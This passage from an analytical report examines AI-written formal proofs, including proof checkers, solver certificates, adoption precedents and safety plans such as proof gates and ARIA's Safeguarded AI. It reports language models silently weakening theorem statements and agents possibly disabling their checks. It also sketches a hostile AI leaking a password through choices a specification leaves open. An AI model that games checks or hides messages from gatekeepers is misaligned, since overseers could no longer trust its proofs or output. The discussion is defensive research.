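The false proof added the compiled result as an extra axiom, which Lean's kernel accepts without checking, so the kernel was not at fault. A single command lists the axioms behind a theorem, and for this proof it shows a fourth axiom besides the three that are standard in Lean. Anyone who receives a proof from an untrusted source should therefore check its axioms as well as run the checker. Hickey's project accepted only the three standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days of the report.

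A kernel can have bugs, so Trail of Bits also recommends alternative kernels such as lean4lean. Different people write these programs from the same rules of logic. If two kernels check a proof, a false one gets through only if it exploits a bug in both.

The rest of the trusted base depends on how the verified program is translated into code that a computer can run. Lean describes SampCert, which adds random noise to data to protect privacy and is part of an Amazon service. The deployed code goes through a separate translation program instead of Lean's compiler, so users have to trust that program, but a bug in Lean's compiler can't affect the deployed code.

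The theorem's statement needs protection too. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a statement to make it easier to prove. The obvious defense is to keep the statement fixed, as in Google DeepMind's work on Signal. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* goes further for translations from Rocq to Lean by having an ordinary program generate the theorem from the original source code. The AI's translation and proof then have to satisfy that theorem.

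Hickey addresses the related problem that people may not understand a long formal statement, even if nobody has altered it. The agents also write a simpler version, and Lean checks that it follows from the full theorem. For binary search, the simpler version might be that a search for 3 in the list 1, 3, 5 returns the second position. Someone who reads only the simpler version learns just part of what the theorem establishes.

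All this assumes a proof assistant with a small kernel. Dafny and Verus instead rely on automatic solvers, which are large programs. To verify a function, Verus in effect asks its solver, z3, for a case that violates the specification. If z3 finds one, anybody can check it. If z3 answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such case exists, there is nothing to look at. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, therefore requires solvers to supply a certificate with each such answer. Here is a small example with two yes-or-no variables, x and y, and four conditions:

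1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of x and y satisfies all four. The certificate shows this in two steps:

- Step 5 states that x is true, and cites conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true and condition 2 would require it to be false.
- Step 6 states that there is a contradiction, and cites step 5 and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 requires y to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false.

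The solver may have searched for hours to find the steps, but the checker only has to follow the citations. The checker can therefore be small enough for someone to verify. Philipp had AI agents write two separate verified checkers for most kinds of certificate, one in Isabelle and one in Rust.

The effort seems justified, since Philipp found errors in three existing certificate checkers and five solvers. One checker accepted a final step that cited no evidence. Another accepted a proof of something false because it read −010 as −8. Some programming languages treat a number with a leading zero as base 8. The solver z3 wrongly reported that a problem about finite sets had no solution, though Verus never sends it problems about finite sets. The version of Verus that Philipp used also has three known bugs that let it accept a false claim about an ordinary program.

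Philipp's checkers certified all 3,726 of the solver's answers for 20 Rust packages, including the checkers' own code. This took about as long as the original verification with Verus, so it roughly doubles the total time. But 17 of the packages were small examples from Philipp's own project, and the format might not cover other people's code.

Philipp also tested the defenses with deliberately false claims. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The ordinary programs around them were supposed to stop agents from changing specifications or adding hidden assumptions, but missed some attempts until Philipp repaired them. These programs also ran with the same permissions as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might still succeed. Running the final check on a computer that the agents can't reach would be safer.

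The agents' own tests were not enough either. The formal description of one translation step failed four of its six reviews, each time after passing those tests. The reviewers were also AI agents, nearly all running the same model, so they may miss the same errors. Philipp still has to trust Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the part of Verus that reads the source code, and the specifications.

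### Too little trust and too much

People lost trust in static analyzers after a few false alarms and stopped reading the warnings. Developers are also wary of AI. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. A proof checker ought to help, because it gives developers a reason to accept a result even if they don't trust the AI that produced it. The survey had no questions about proofs, so it can't show whether developers distinguish between trusting the checker and trusting the AI.

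People can also trust proofs too much. De Millo and colleagues described a "Titanic effect," in which designers who believe a system can't fail remove the safeguards that would have limited the damage. Their example was Euclid, a programming language for verified software. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

The harm from this depends on how much of the program the proof covers. Suppose a program has ten serious bugs, and tests would find half of the bugs in any part of it. A proof eliminates every bug in the part it covers.

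| | Bugs left if the team also tests | Bugs left if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No proof | 5 | 10 |
| Proof covers the code with 8 of the bugs | 1 | 2 |
| Proof covers the code with 2 of the bugs | 4 | 8 |

If a team replaces its tests with the broad proof, its program goes from five bugs to two, but if it replaces them with the narrow proof, the program ends up with eight, even though that proof is correct. Intel's proof about the Core i7's execution unit was broad enough to replace tests, but few of the recent AI-written proofs cover that much of a product.

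Specialists mostly know this and continue to test verified code. A manager or customer who sees only the word "verified" cannot tell a broad proof from a narrow one. Paulson recalls that Avra Cohn criticized exaggerated claims about verified systems as early as 1989. Such a claim could easily be made about Hickey's processor. In the version submitted in August 2026, 288 of the 902 storage elements (32%) came from designs that Lean had checked. AI agents designed the other 614 without such a proof. Hickey states this openly, but someone who read only a headline about a "verified chip" would not know it.

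There is only anecdotal evidence of how people without training in formal methods interpret claims that software is verified. In a Hacker News discussion of the bugs in lean-zip, one commenter stressed that the fault was in Lean's runtime, not in the kernel that checks proofs. Another thought that bugs anywhere in the running program should count. If an overflow lets someone steal all your bitcoins, it is little comfort that the overflow was in the runtime, especially if the seller advertised the software as formally verified. Both commenters had the facts right, but they disagreed about how much of the program the word "verified" should cover.

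Philipp's answer is to attach to every result a list of everything it still depends on. For lean-zip, a short version might read: "Decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under one gigabyte. The proof does not cover reading ZIP archives or Lean's runtime." A customer could understand that without knowing Lean, and it includes both places where the fuzzers found bugs.

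## How good a guide static analysis is

The history of static analysis suggests a forecast for AI-written proofs. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Static analyzers spread slowly and only partially, because developers found the reports hard to understand, nobody clearly had to act on them, and much of the benefit went to other people.
2. AI-written proofs face the same conditions.
3. Therefore, proofs will also spread slowly and only partially.

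The historical claim that static analysis spread slowly is right about separate tools, which people had to pay for and run, and whose output they had to read. Johnson wrote lint in the 1970s, while Infer and Tricorder took hold only in the 2010s. But Johnson wrote lint to check that a call to a function matches its definition, and C compilers have long since taken over that check. C programmers now rely on it every day without thinking of it as static analysis. If such checks count, static analysis is one of the most widely adopted techniques in programming.

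Some parts of the explanation for static analysis's slow adoption are better supported than others. Facebook's developers began fixing most of Infer's warnings once the warnings appeared in code review. This is about as close to an experiment as the history of static analysis gets, and it suggests that where warnings appear matters. The evidence that it matters who benefits is weaker, because it comes from comparing very different industries.

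### What proofs and warnings have in common

Developers have to understand why a proof failed, just as they have to understand a static analyzer's warning. Anyone who relies on a successful proof also has to know what it covers.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the result. Suppose an outside team proves that a library's binary search never crashes, and a maintainer's edit breaks the proof the day before a release. If none of the maintainers feels responsible for the proof, the quickest solution is to turn the check off. Users won't notice, because the check doesn't affect how the program runs. Facebook's overnight bug lists had the same weakness, since the Infer team produced them and other engineers were supposed to act on them.

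Much of the benefit of both proofs and static analysis warnings goes to people other than the software's developers, as the OpenSSL example showed. Writing a proof takes less work with AI, but the same people benefit from it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Static analysis gives developers warnings to work through, and new code brings more of them. Suppose developers add ten security bugs to a program every year, and once a year they search for bugs and remove half of those present. The number left after each search settles at ten, however long they keep searching, because the next year's ten new bugs bring it to 20 and the search removes half. If the team instead has a proof that rules out this kind of bug, and rechecks it after every change, the number stays at zero in the code the proof covers.

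A search that found 90% of the bugs would leave only about one, so better bug hunting could remove most of this advantage, but an attacker may need only one bug. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will lose a race against AI-assisted attackers because they have to find every bug. Its main example is Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months. Attackers with similar models could have found some of those bugs first.

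A system that has been proved correct may still need patches, because bugs can remain outside the specification or in the trusted base, as the overflow in Lean's runtime did. Galois, which works on formal verification, therefore goes too far when it calls the process of proving a system correct "the last patch you need". Mozilla also fixed all 423 bugs in the Firefox example without proofs, which supports a more optimistic view of patching.

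Proofs also avoid the churn that annoyed Coverity's customers, because a finished proof stays valid when a company switches to another AI model. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says users can export a proof and check it with different checkers, two of which are themselves verified.

Another difference from the past is that AI can supply a repair with each finding. Google has connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for the cause of a bug and writes a patch, because more findings had meant more work for maintainers. But AI repair helps verification's competitors, static analysis and fuzzing, as much as it helps verification.

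Hickey argues that developers who work with AI agents need proofs for their own benefit, because one person can safely direct several agents only if something reliable checks their output. Hickey therefore considers verification essential to productivity. If this is right, the person who puts in the effort to get a proof also benefits from it. The evidence is a single project by a specialist in formal methods, and Hickey does not claim that others would get the same results.

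Static analysis is therefore a fairly good guide to how teams will respond to proofs that outsiders hand them, but a poor guide to the use of proofs that agents write and check as part of their own work.

### Rust in Android

Memory-safe languages, fuzzing and optional type checking may be better precedents. All three put checks inside tools that developers used anyway, such as compilers, bug trackers or code editors.

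C and C++ allow a program to use memory that it has already released or that belongs to something else. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could do this. Arguing would not have helped the programmer who defended such code in Coverity's trial if the program had been written in Rust, because it would not have compiled. Developers can lift some of Rust's restrictions in blocks marked "unsafe", which contain about 4% of Android's Rust code.

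Rust's first stable version came out in 2015. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) shows that Google's developers added very little Rust to Android from 2020 to 2022, about as much Rust as C++ in 2024, and slightly more Rust than C++ in the first three quarters of 2025. Memory safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site. In 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities, compared with an industry norm of 70%.

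Vander Stoep estimates that Android has 0.2 memory safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, and about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on a single bug in roughly five million lines, and Google fixed that bug before release. People have had much longer to find bugs in the older code. But even if the true figure for Rust were 100 times higher, it would still be a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++.

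Rust also saved developers time. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Teams may have chosen Rust for the parts of Android that suited it best, which would exaggerate the differences, although many of the same people write both languages.

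If proofs follow this pattern, companies will mainly verify new code and leave most old code unverified, and they will value the time saved as well as the security. But Rust enforces memory rules that suit almost every program, so developers don't have to write a specification. Its success is therefore good evidence that companies will adopt proofs of generic properties, but weak evidence that they will adopt proofs of functional specifications.

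### OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzing is the closest precedent, since Anthropic's no-crash theorems started from OSS-Fuzz harnesses. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016. By August 2023 it had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects, according to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026). *Raise or Check?* (2026) reports that it covered 1,320 projects two years later, so it was still growing, but not very fast.

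Maintainers usually act on fuzzing reports. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) collected 72,660 reports from the OSS-Fuzz issue tracker, of which 56,173 (77%) were marked "Fixed". This is about as high as Infer's fix rate in code review, even though many of the fuzzing reports arrive long after the developer has finished the change.

OSS-Fuzz probably makes up for the bad timing by including an input that crashes the program with its reports and by giving maintainers a deadline. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) explains that a report stays private only until the project fixes the bug or 90 days have passed.

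Google paid for much of this adoption. Besides running the service, it offered contributors $1,000 to $20,000 for connecting a project to OSS-Fuzz, and had paid out $600,000 by the time it expanded the rewards, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations*.

Someone still has to write the harness, and its design determines which parts of the code the fuzzer reaches. Writing a harness is similar to choosing a specification, and AI has already made harnesses easier to write. The Hacker News (2024) reports that AI-written harnesses extended testing to another 370,000 lines of code across 272 C and C++ projects. They also uncovered a bug in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google believes the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

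If proofs are adopted the way fuzzing was, a sponsor will offer them as a free service, and in about ten years they will cover a thousand or so important libraries, while most other software will have none. Even this may be optimistic, because changes to a library's internals often break a proof about its machine code but usually don't break a fuzzing harness. Fuzzing also produces crashes that maintainers can inspect, whereas a successful proof gives them nothing to look at.

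### TypeScript

Microsoft released TypeScript in 2012 as a version of JavaScript with optional types. A type records what kind of value a variable may hold. In JavaScript, adding the number 5 to the text "20" gives the text "205". An online shop that reads a $20 price from a web form as text and adds $5 for delivery could therefore charge $205. If the developer has declared that prices must be numbers, TypeScript reports the mistake before the program runs.

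Developers can add types to a program one file at a time. Code editors use the types to suggest names and point out errors, so the person who writes a type benefits within seconds. In August 2025 TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript to become the most used language on GitHub, according to GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*. This ranking doesn't measure how many bugs the types prevent.

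A type is a very small specification. Volunteers have written types for thousands of JavaScript libraries that lacked them, so outsiders can supply specifications if they are short enough. If proofs follow this pattern, developers will write short, weak specifications where they help right away. But a type leaves almost everything unspecified. A type checker would accept the discount function in Mugnier and colleagues' study whether it calculated $20 or $80, because both are numbers.

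| Precedent | How long it took | What developers had to write | What it predicts for proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust in Android | 10 years from the first stable version until new Rust exceeded new C++ | Code in a new language | Generic guarantees for new code |
| OSS-Fuzz | 9 years to reach 1,320 projects | A harness | Sponsored proofs for important libraries |
| TypeScript | Almost 13 years to become GitHub's most used language | As many types as they wanted | Short specifications that leave a lot open |

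All three took around a decade, even though they avoided some of the problems that static analyzers had. Most of that time was before coding agents existed, so it doesn't show how much faster organizations adopt new tools now.

### Two views on the speed of adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI improves. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they tested whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

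Formal verification involves both writing proofs and deciding what a program should do. AI will probably continue to improve quickly at writing proofs, because a proof checker can verify every one. Deciding what a program should do is open-ended.

The best evidence for a slow pace comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Using data from 718 companies up to March 2026, they compared companies that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 23%. But the number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute this to code review, which took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often.

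A rough calculation shows why such a small gain is plausible. Choudhuri and colleagues cite studies in which developers spend only about a tenth of their day writing code. If AI reduced this time to zero, the same work would take 90% as long, so developers could complete about 11% more. Agents can also help with other tasks, so the gain could be larger.

Companies' own accounts are similar. People at 58 companies that use Claude, interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), said the most valuable uses often required reorganizing roles and workplaces. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) describes hearing from executives about teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive. These teams reportedly finish projects that had occupied dozens of people for months, but cause infighting instead of a company-wide boom.

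However, coding agents have spread much faster than any of the three precedents. In mid-October 2025, 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of them, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). By February 2026 the estimate was 22% to 29%, based on the 128,018 projects examined in *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). *Agentic Much?* also found that large, mature projects used agents about as often as small ones.

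Usage then grew even faster. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to figures from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) summarized in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). These are minimum figures, because GitHub can't detect every agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports from OpenAI's own data that the number of people using its coding agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Adoption was lower and less even outside OpenAI than inside it.

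The two sides disagree less about adoption than about its effects. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) themselves call adoption in software "exceptionally rapid", but they argue that AI speeds up the middle stage of the work, while deciding what to build and delivering it remain hard to automate. Chen and Stratton's data end just before most of the growth that GitHub reports, so companies may have reduced the review bottleneck since then. The bottleneck may also have worsened, because 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

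Developers can often start using a coding agent by themselves and benefit the same day. Proofs could spread about as quickly if agents wrote them without being asked and proved only generic properties that nobody has to approve. Proofs will spread more slowly if a team has to agree on a specification, review every change to it and hold back releases when a proof fails, because these are decisions for the whole organization.

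The review bottleneck is the best evidence that organizations are slow to benefit from AI, but it may also give them a reason to adopt verification. If review limits how much a company can produce, the company has a reason to pay for anything that shortens it. Stronger compiler guarantees seem to have shortened review for Rust code.

### Signs that would separate the two forecasts

Some impressive news would be only weak evidence of fast adoption, because it is likely even if adoption is slow. Suppose someone considers fast and slow adoption equally likely, and a new record for the largest software proof has, say, a 90% chance of appearing within a year if adoption is fast and an 80% chance if it is slow. Seeing that record should raise their probability of fast adoption only from 50% to 53%. News with an 80% chance of appearing if adoption is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow would raise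 it to 80%.

New startups and downloads of Lean are weak signs for the same reason. These would be more informative:

| Where to look | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The 123 libraries in Anthropic's project | Only a sponsor reruns the proofs | Maintainers run them on every change and hold back releases that fail |
| Popular coding agents | They write proofs when a user asks | They prove generic properties by default |
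| Specifications | Specialists write most of them | Ordinary developers update them along with the code |
| Broken proofs | Teams turn them off | Teams have agents repair them before merging the change |
| Code review | Teams with proofs spend as much time on it as before | They spend measurably less |
| Who pays | AI companies, governments and foundations | Ordinary software companies |

The libraries offer the earliest test, because anyone can look up which checks an open-source project runs. If none of the 123 runs its proof regularly by the end of 2027, the slow forecast will look much stronger.

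Agents' default settings could change much more suddenly. A single update to a popular coding agent could add proofs to millions of code changes, which would bring proofs into regular use, the third rung of the ladder of adoption. It would take longer to find out whether developers act on the results. The figures Facebook and Google collected for their analyzers would help show this, namely how many reported problems developers fix and how often they complain that a report was not useful.

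## Safety plans that depend on AI-written proofs

Some AI safety plans need only a few companies to use proofs, while others need nearly everyone to.

| Plan | What someone must prove | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Widely used software is free of certain kinds of bugs | The people who maintain and install that software |
| Proof gate | Each piece of work from an AI system meets its specification | Whoever uses the AI system |
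| Guaranteed safe AI | An AI system's actions keep the risk of harm below a stated limit | In the most ambitious versions, every developer of powerful AI |

### Hardening shared software

The hardening plan is a response to AI-aided attacks. Galois mentions an attempted intrusion into the water system of the Monterrey area in Mexico, home to more than five million people, by attackers who used Claude and GPT models. The company wants to measure how well AI writes proofs about software, combine today's separate verification tools, and then verify critical systems, including those that AI runs on.

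Some evidence suggests that this kind of protection works. *Safeguarded AI* (Nora Ammann, 2026) reports that in a program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by hired experts, even on a crewed helicopter.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* looks for programs that are short enough to verify and common enough to matter. Its candidates include Amazon's Firecracker (50,000 lines), the compression library zlib (55,000), curl's library libcurl (149,000) and the database SQLite (156,000). The essay bases its estimates on seL4, whose 10,000 lines took 20 person-years to verify, and assumes that the effort grows with the square of a program's length. Libcurl is about 15 times as long as seL4, so it would take about 220 times the effort, or 4,400 person-years. The same rule gives 320 million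 person-years for Linux's 40 million lines.

According to the essay, AI would most plausibly make this work 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years. The gain was much larger in at least one project, in which Theorem Labs had AI agents translate 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean and prove the translations correct. People spent about two days on this instead of an estimated 2.75 years, a speed-up of about 350 times. The same speed-up would reduce the work on libcurl to about 13 person-years. But libcurl is messier than a textbook, and the square rule comes from limited data on human-written proofs, so it may not apply to AI agents.

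A finished proof doesn't protect anyone until people run the verified code. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for encrypting web traffic. It has few users compared with OpenSSL, partly because its interface is different, so developers would have to rewrite their programs to use it. Anthropic's proofs about existing libraries largely avoid this problem.

Old systems are harder to verify. Many banks and governments still depend on COBOL, a language from 1959 that exists in many incompatible versions. A verifier needs a precise definition of the language, and an attempt to write one in the 1990s covered only "40% of COBOL". Operators of critical infrastructure can also be slow to install even urgent security patches, so a water company might run unverified software for years after a verified version is available.

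### Accepting AI's work only with a proof

With a proof gate, people don't have to trust the AI system, because they check everything it delivers. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro says in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that our infrastructure should refuse any request from an AI unless the AI proves that the request obeys our rules. A simple proof checker can then control a much more capable system.

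In The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 interview *Alignment with Awakening*, David Dalrymple, who founded the British research program Safeguarded AI, compares unsafe AI to uranium. Uranium is dangerous, but people can use it inside an engineered container. The AI would work on an isolated computer, and only software or designs with a valid proof would leave that computer.

A hostile AI might still misuse any choice that the specification leaves open. Suppose a value occurs twice in an array, and the specification allows a binary search to return either position. The program could then return the first position to signal a 0 and the second to signal a 1. Eight searches could leak one letter of a password. If the specification requires the first position, the program can't leak anything this way.

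Dalrymple would therefore give a superintelligent system only problems with exactly one right answer. The specification for a protective mask, for example, would set its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape. The AI would have to prove that only one design satisfies them all. For software, the tiebreaker could be length, but proving that no shorter program works may be much harder than proving that a given program works.

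Dalrymple estimates that 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that could have such a specification. A company that used AI only for these tasks would leave at least 88% of the economy to less cautious competitors. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker welcomes verified software tools but thinks that they would be uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI and are no substitute for work on AI safety.

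A less strict gate would suit ordinary software development, where the main worry is mistakes. Theorem Labs proposes that people review one specification for a whole class of tasks, such as translating code or making it faster without changing its results. The amount of human review then stays the same however much code the agents write. This doesn't work as well for new features, because someone has to decide what each feature should do.

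Specifying what a program must not do to other systems is also difficult. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* thinks it is realistic to prove that a program has no buffer overflows, or even that it always behaves as its developer intended. But suppose a database server on the internet has an unknown bug that a certain sequence of ordinary requests would trigger. To prove that the program never sends this sequence, a developer would need to know about the bug or have a model of the server's code. A gate can therefore protect a program from attackers more easily than it can stop the program from harming other systems.

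### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to deal with effects on the outside world by modeling it. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

- The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. It can leave out a lot, but it should cover every effect that matters for safety and, where possible, err on the side of caution.
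- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a proof, or a comparable assurance, that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a water tank. The tank holds 100 cubic meters, and the pump can add at most 5 per minute. A separate switch measures the level at the start of each minute and turns the pump off for that minute if the level is above 95.

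The safety specification is that the tank never overflows. If the level is 95 or less, one minute of pumping can raise it to 100 at most. If it is above 95, the pump is off and the level can't rise. So a tank that starts at 100 or less never overflows, whatever the AI does. Nobody has to understand the AI, because the proof is about the pump and the switch.

If the sensor can fail, the result is a probability. Suppose the chance of failure in the world model is at most one in a million per day. The chance of an overflow within a year is then at most 365 in a million, or about 0.04%.

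Real systems are rarely this easy to analyze. Engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles into a stable state. Maurer's proof that a sorting program finishes relies on a similar quantity. A Lyapunov function may be very hard to find but is much easier to check, and Ammann hopes that AI can find them for systems as complicated as power grids.

A neural network that makes decisions is a particular problem because nobody can find its rules by reading its code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests extracting part of what a network has learned and rewriting it as verified code. Tegmark describes a small example in *Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI. An automatic method turned a network that had learned to add numbers into a Python program, and the researchers then used Dafny to prove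 that the program adds all numbers correctly. But this may not work for everything a network can do. The Singapore report points out that a physicist could probably write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognizes faces the way the physicist's own brain does.

Tegmark and Omohundro made a related proposal in "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (2023). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can do. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro explains that the aim is mainly to build software, hardware and institutions that a hostile AI can't exploit. For example, a machine that makes DNA would make only sequences with a digital signature from an official body. If someone tampered with the machine, it would delete the cryptographic keys it needs to work. Similar protections on AI chips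 would let people limit how much computing power an AI uses and whether it can copy itself.

### What ARIA has funded

Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the best-funded attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the program's budget as £59 million. When the program began in 2024, it was supposed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help create an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, a system that checks the AI's output against a world model and a safety specification.

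ARIA has since given up large parts of this plan. It had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit that would adapt AI models to the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that a specialized team no longer seemed worth the money. ARIA stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to tools for modeling and proof.

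It also dropped the second round of physical-world applications, such as energy networks and clinical trials. These were meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots. But by then companies had made powerful general models openly available, which ARIA had hoped might not happen.

The amounts for each part come from ARIA's 2024 call for applications, a 2026 notice in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and an earlier notice from Innovate UK Business Connect:

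| Part | Funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of world models and specifications | No total available | Some projects have ended and others continue |
| Software platform and user interfaces | £14.2 million for three to six teams | Work continues, with extra money |
| Specialized AI models | £18 million | ARIA canceled this in November 2025 |
| Physical-world applications | £5.4 million, then £8.4 million | ARIA canceled the second round |
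| Cybersecurity | £2.5 to £3.5 million per building team, £2 to £3 million for a team of attackers | First call closed on July 1, 2026 |

Most of the results so far are theoretical. The projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple said the definition would come out in September. A proof database that many AI agents can use at once was at a very early stage, and no world-modeling tools were available to try. Dalrymple expected some useful ones by the end of 2027, when the program ends.

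One applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those supply chains. In cybersecurity, ARIA wants production-quality software with machine-checked security proofs, and plans to have a separate team attack each verified system. These attacks should help reveal dangers that the specifications leave out. But according to ARIA's funding page in mid-November 2026, the winners of the first call were still to be announced "in the coming months".

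The purpose of the program, the largest in guaranteed safe AI, has also shifted in practice toward the hardening plan. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director in 2026, writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

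Even if ARIA's tools work, a guarantee is only as reliable as its world model. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world in symbols precisely enough to rule out the most serious AI threats.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for bugs, but this did not cover faulty transistors or the landing as a whole. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If that is right, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

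Dickson thinks dangerous biology is much harder still. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one might have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a human body would also require detailed data about that particular body. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

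Supporters reply that Dickson attacks stronger claims than they made. Omohundro agrees that AI can't currently determine whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmful. The DNA machine only has to check for a signature, which is an ordinary computing problem, though a person or committee still has to decide which sequences to sign. Dalrymple would verify that a robotic factory makes only protective masks, not that a genetic sequence is harmless.

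They also point out that a proof doesn't have to simulate everything. A weight on a spring will bounce in a complicated way if someone keeps nudging it, but if nobody adds energy, it can never move farther than its initial energy allows. Likewise, a world model that can't predict the weather in 15 years could still support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is less than 1%. The water tank proof also doesn't predict the water level at any particular time.

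This is a good reply to the demand for complete simulations, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are right. In the water tank example, someone has to find out how often the sensor fails, probably by testing many sensors. If an attacker learns to jam it, the figure of one in a million per day no longer holds. Dickson would call the figure an estimate, not a guarantee. Omohundro accepts that proofs can't prevent physical failures, and hopes to put reliable limits on how likely they are and how much damage they do.

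Omohundro and another commenter used bridges as an example to discuss the problem of attackers. Engineers follow design rules that produce very reliable bridges, so an AI could be required to prove in Lean that its design follows them. The other commenter objected that these rules assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could probably make it do so while following every rule. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand such an adversary, and argued that the rules have to become much stricter.

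People also depart from designs. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Omohundro suggested that provable designs could limit such failures, but a commenter pointed out that managers, shipbuilders and operators can cut corners after the engineers have finished. Omohundro replied that robots will eventually do much of this work and that provable rules can govern them. That might help, but the guarantee would then depend on changes far beyond the AI system.

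Dalrymple is more optimistic about the science, because the laws that matter for critical infrastructure are mostly known and good scientific theories tend to be short enough for people to review. But turning this knowledge into a usable world model might take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

Dickson also doubted that AI progress would help much before it was too late. That seems too pessimistic about writing proofs, since AI agents have now completed proofs that few people would have attempted. The doubt may still be justified for world models, because a proof checker can't be used to test whether a model matches reality.

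Supporters defend guaranteed safe AI mainly by making narrower claims. Proving that a DNA machine checks signatures is much more plausible than proving that an AI system never helps anyone make a dangerous virus. But the narrower proof gives less protection, especially if someone else sells a machine that doesn't check.

### How the plans compare with past adoption

The plans differ a good deal on the conditions that helped static analysis and earlier formal verification to spread:

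| Condition | Hardening | Proof gate | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work can go ahead | Mostly. Developers can release a library while a proof is unfinished. | Doubtful. Correct work without a proof has to wait. | Doubtful. A cautious world model will rule out some harmless actions. |
| Fits into development | Partly. Agents can repair proofs, but each change takes computing time. | Mostly. Agents can finish the proof before a person sees the code. | Poorly. Engineers have to keep a model of the outside world up to date. |
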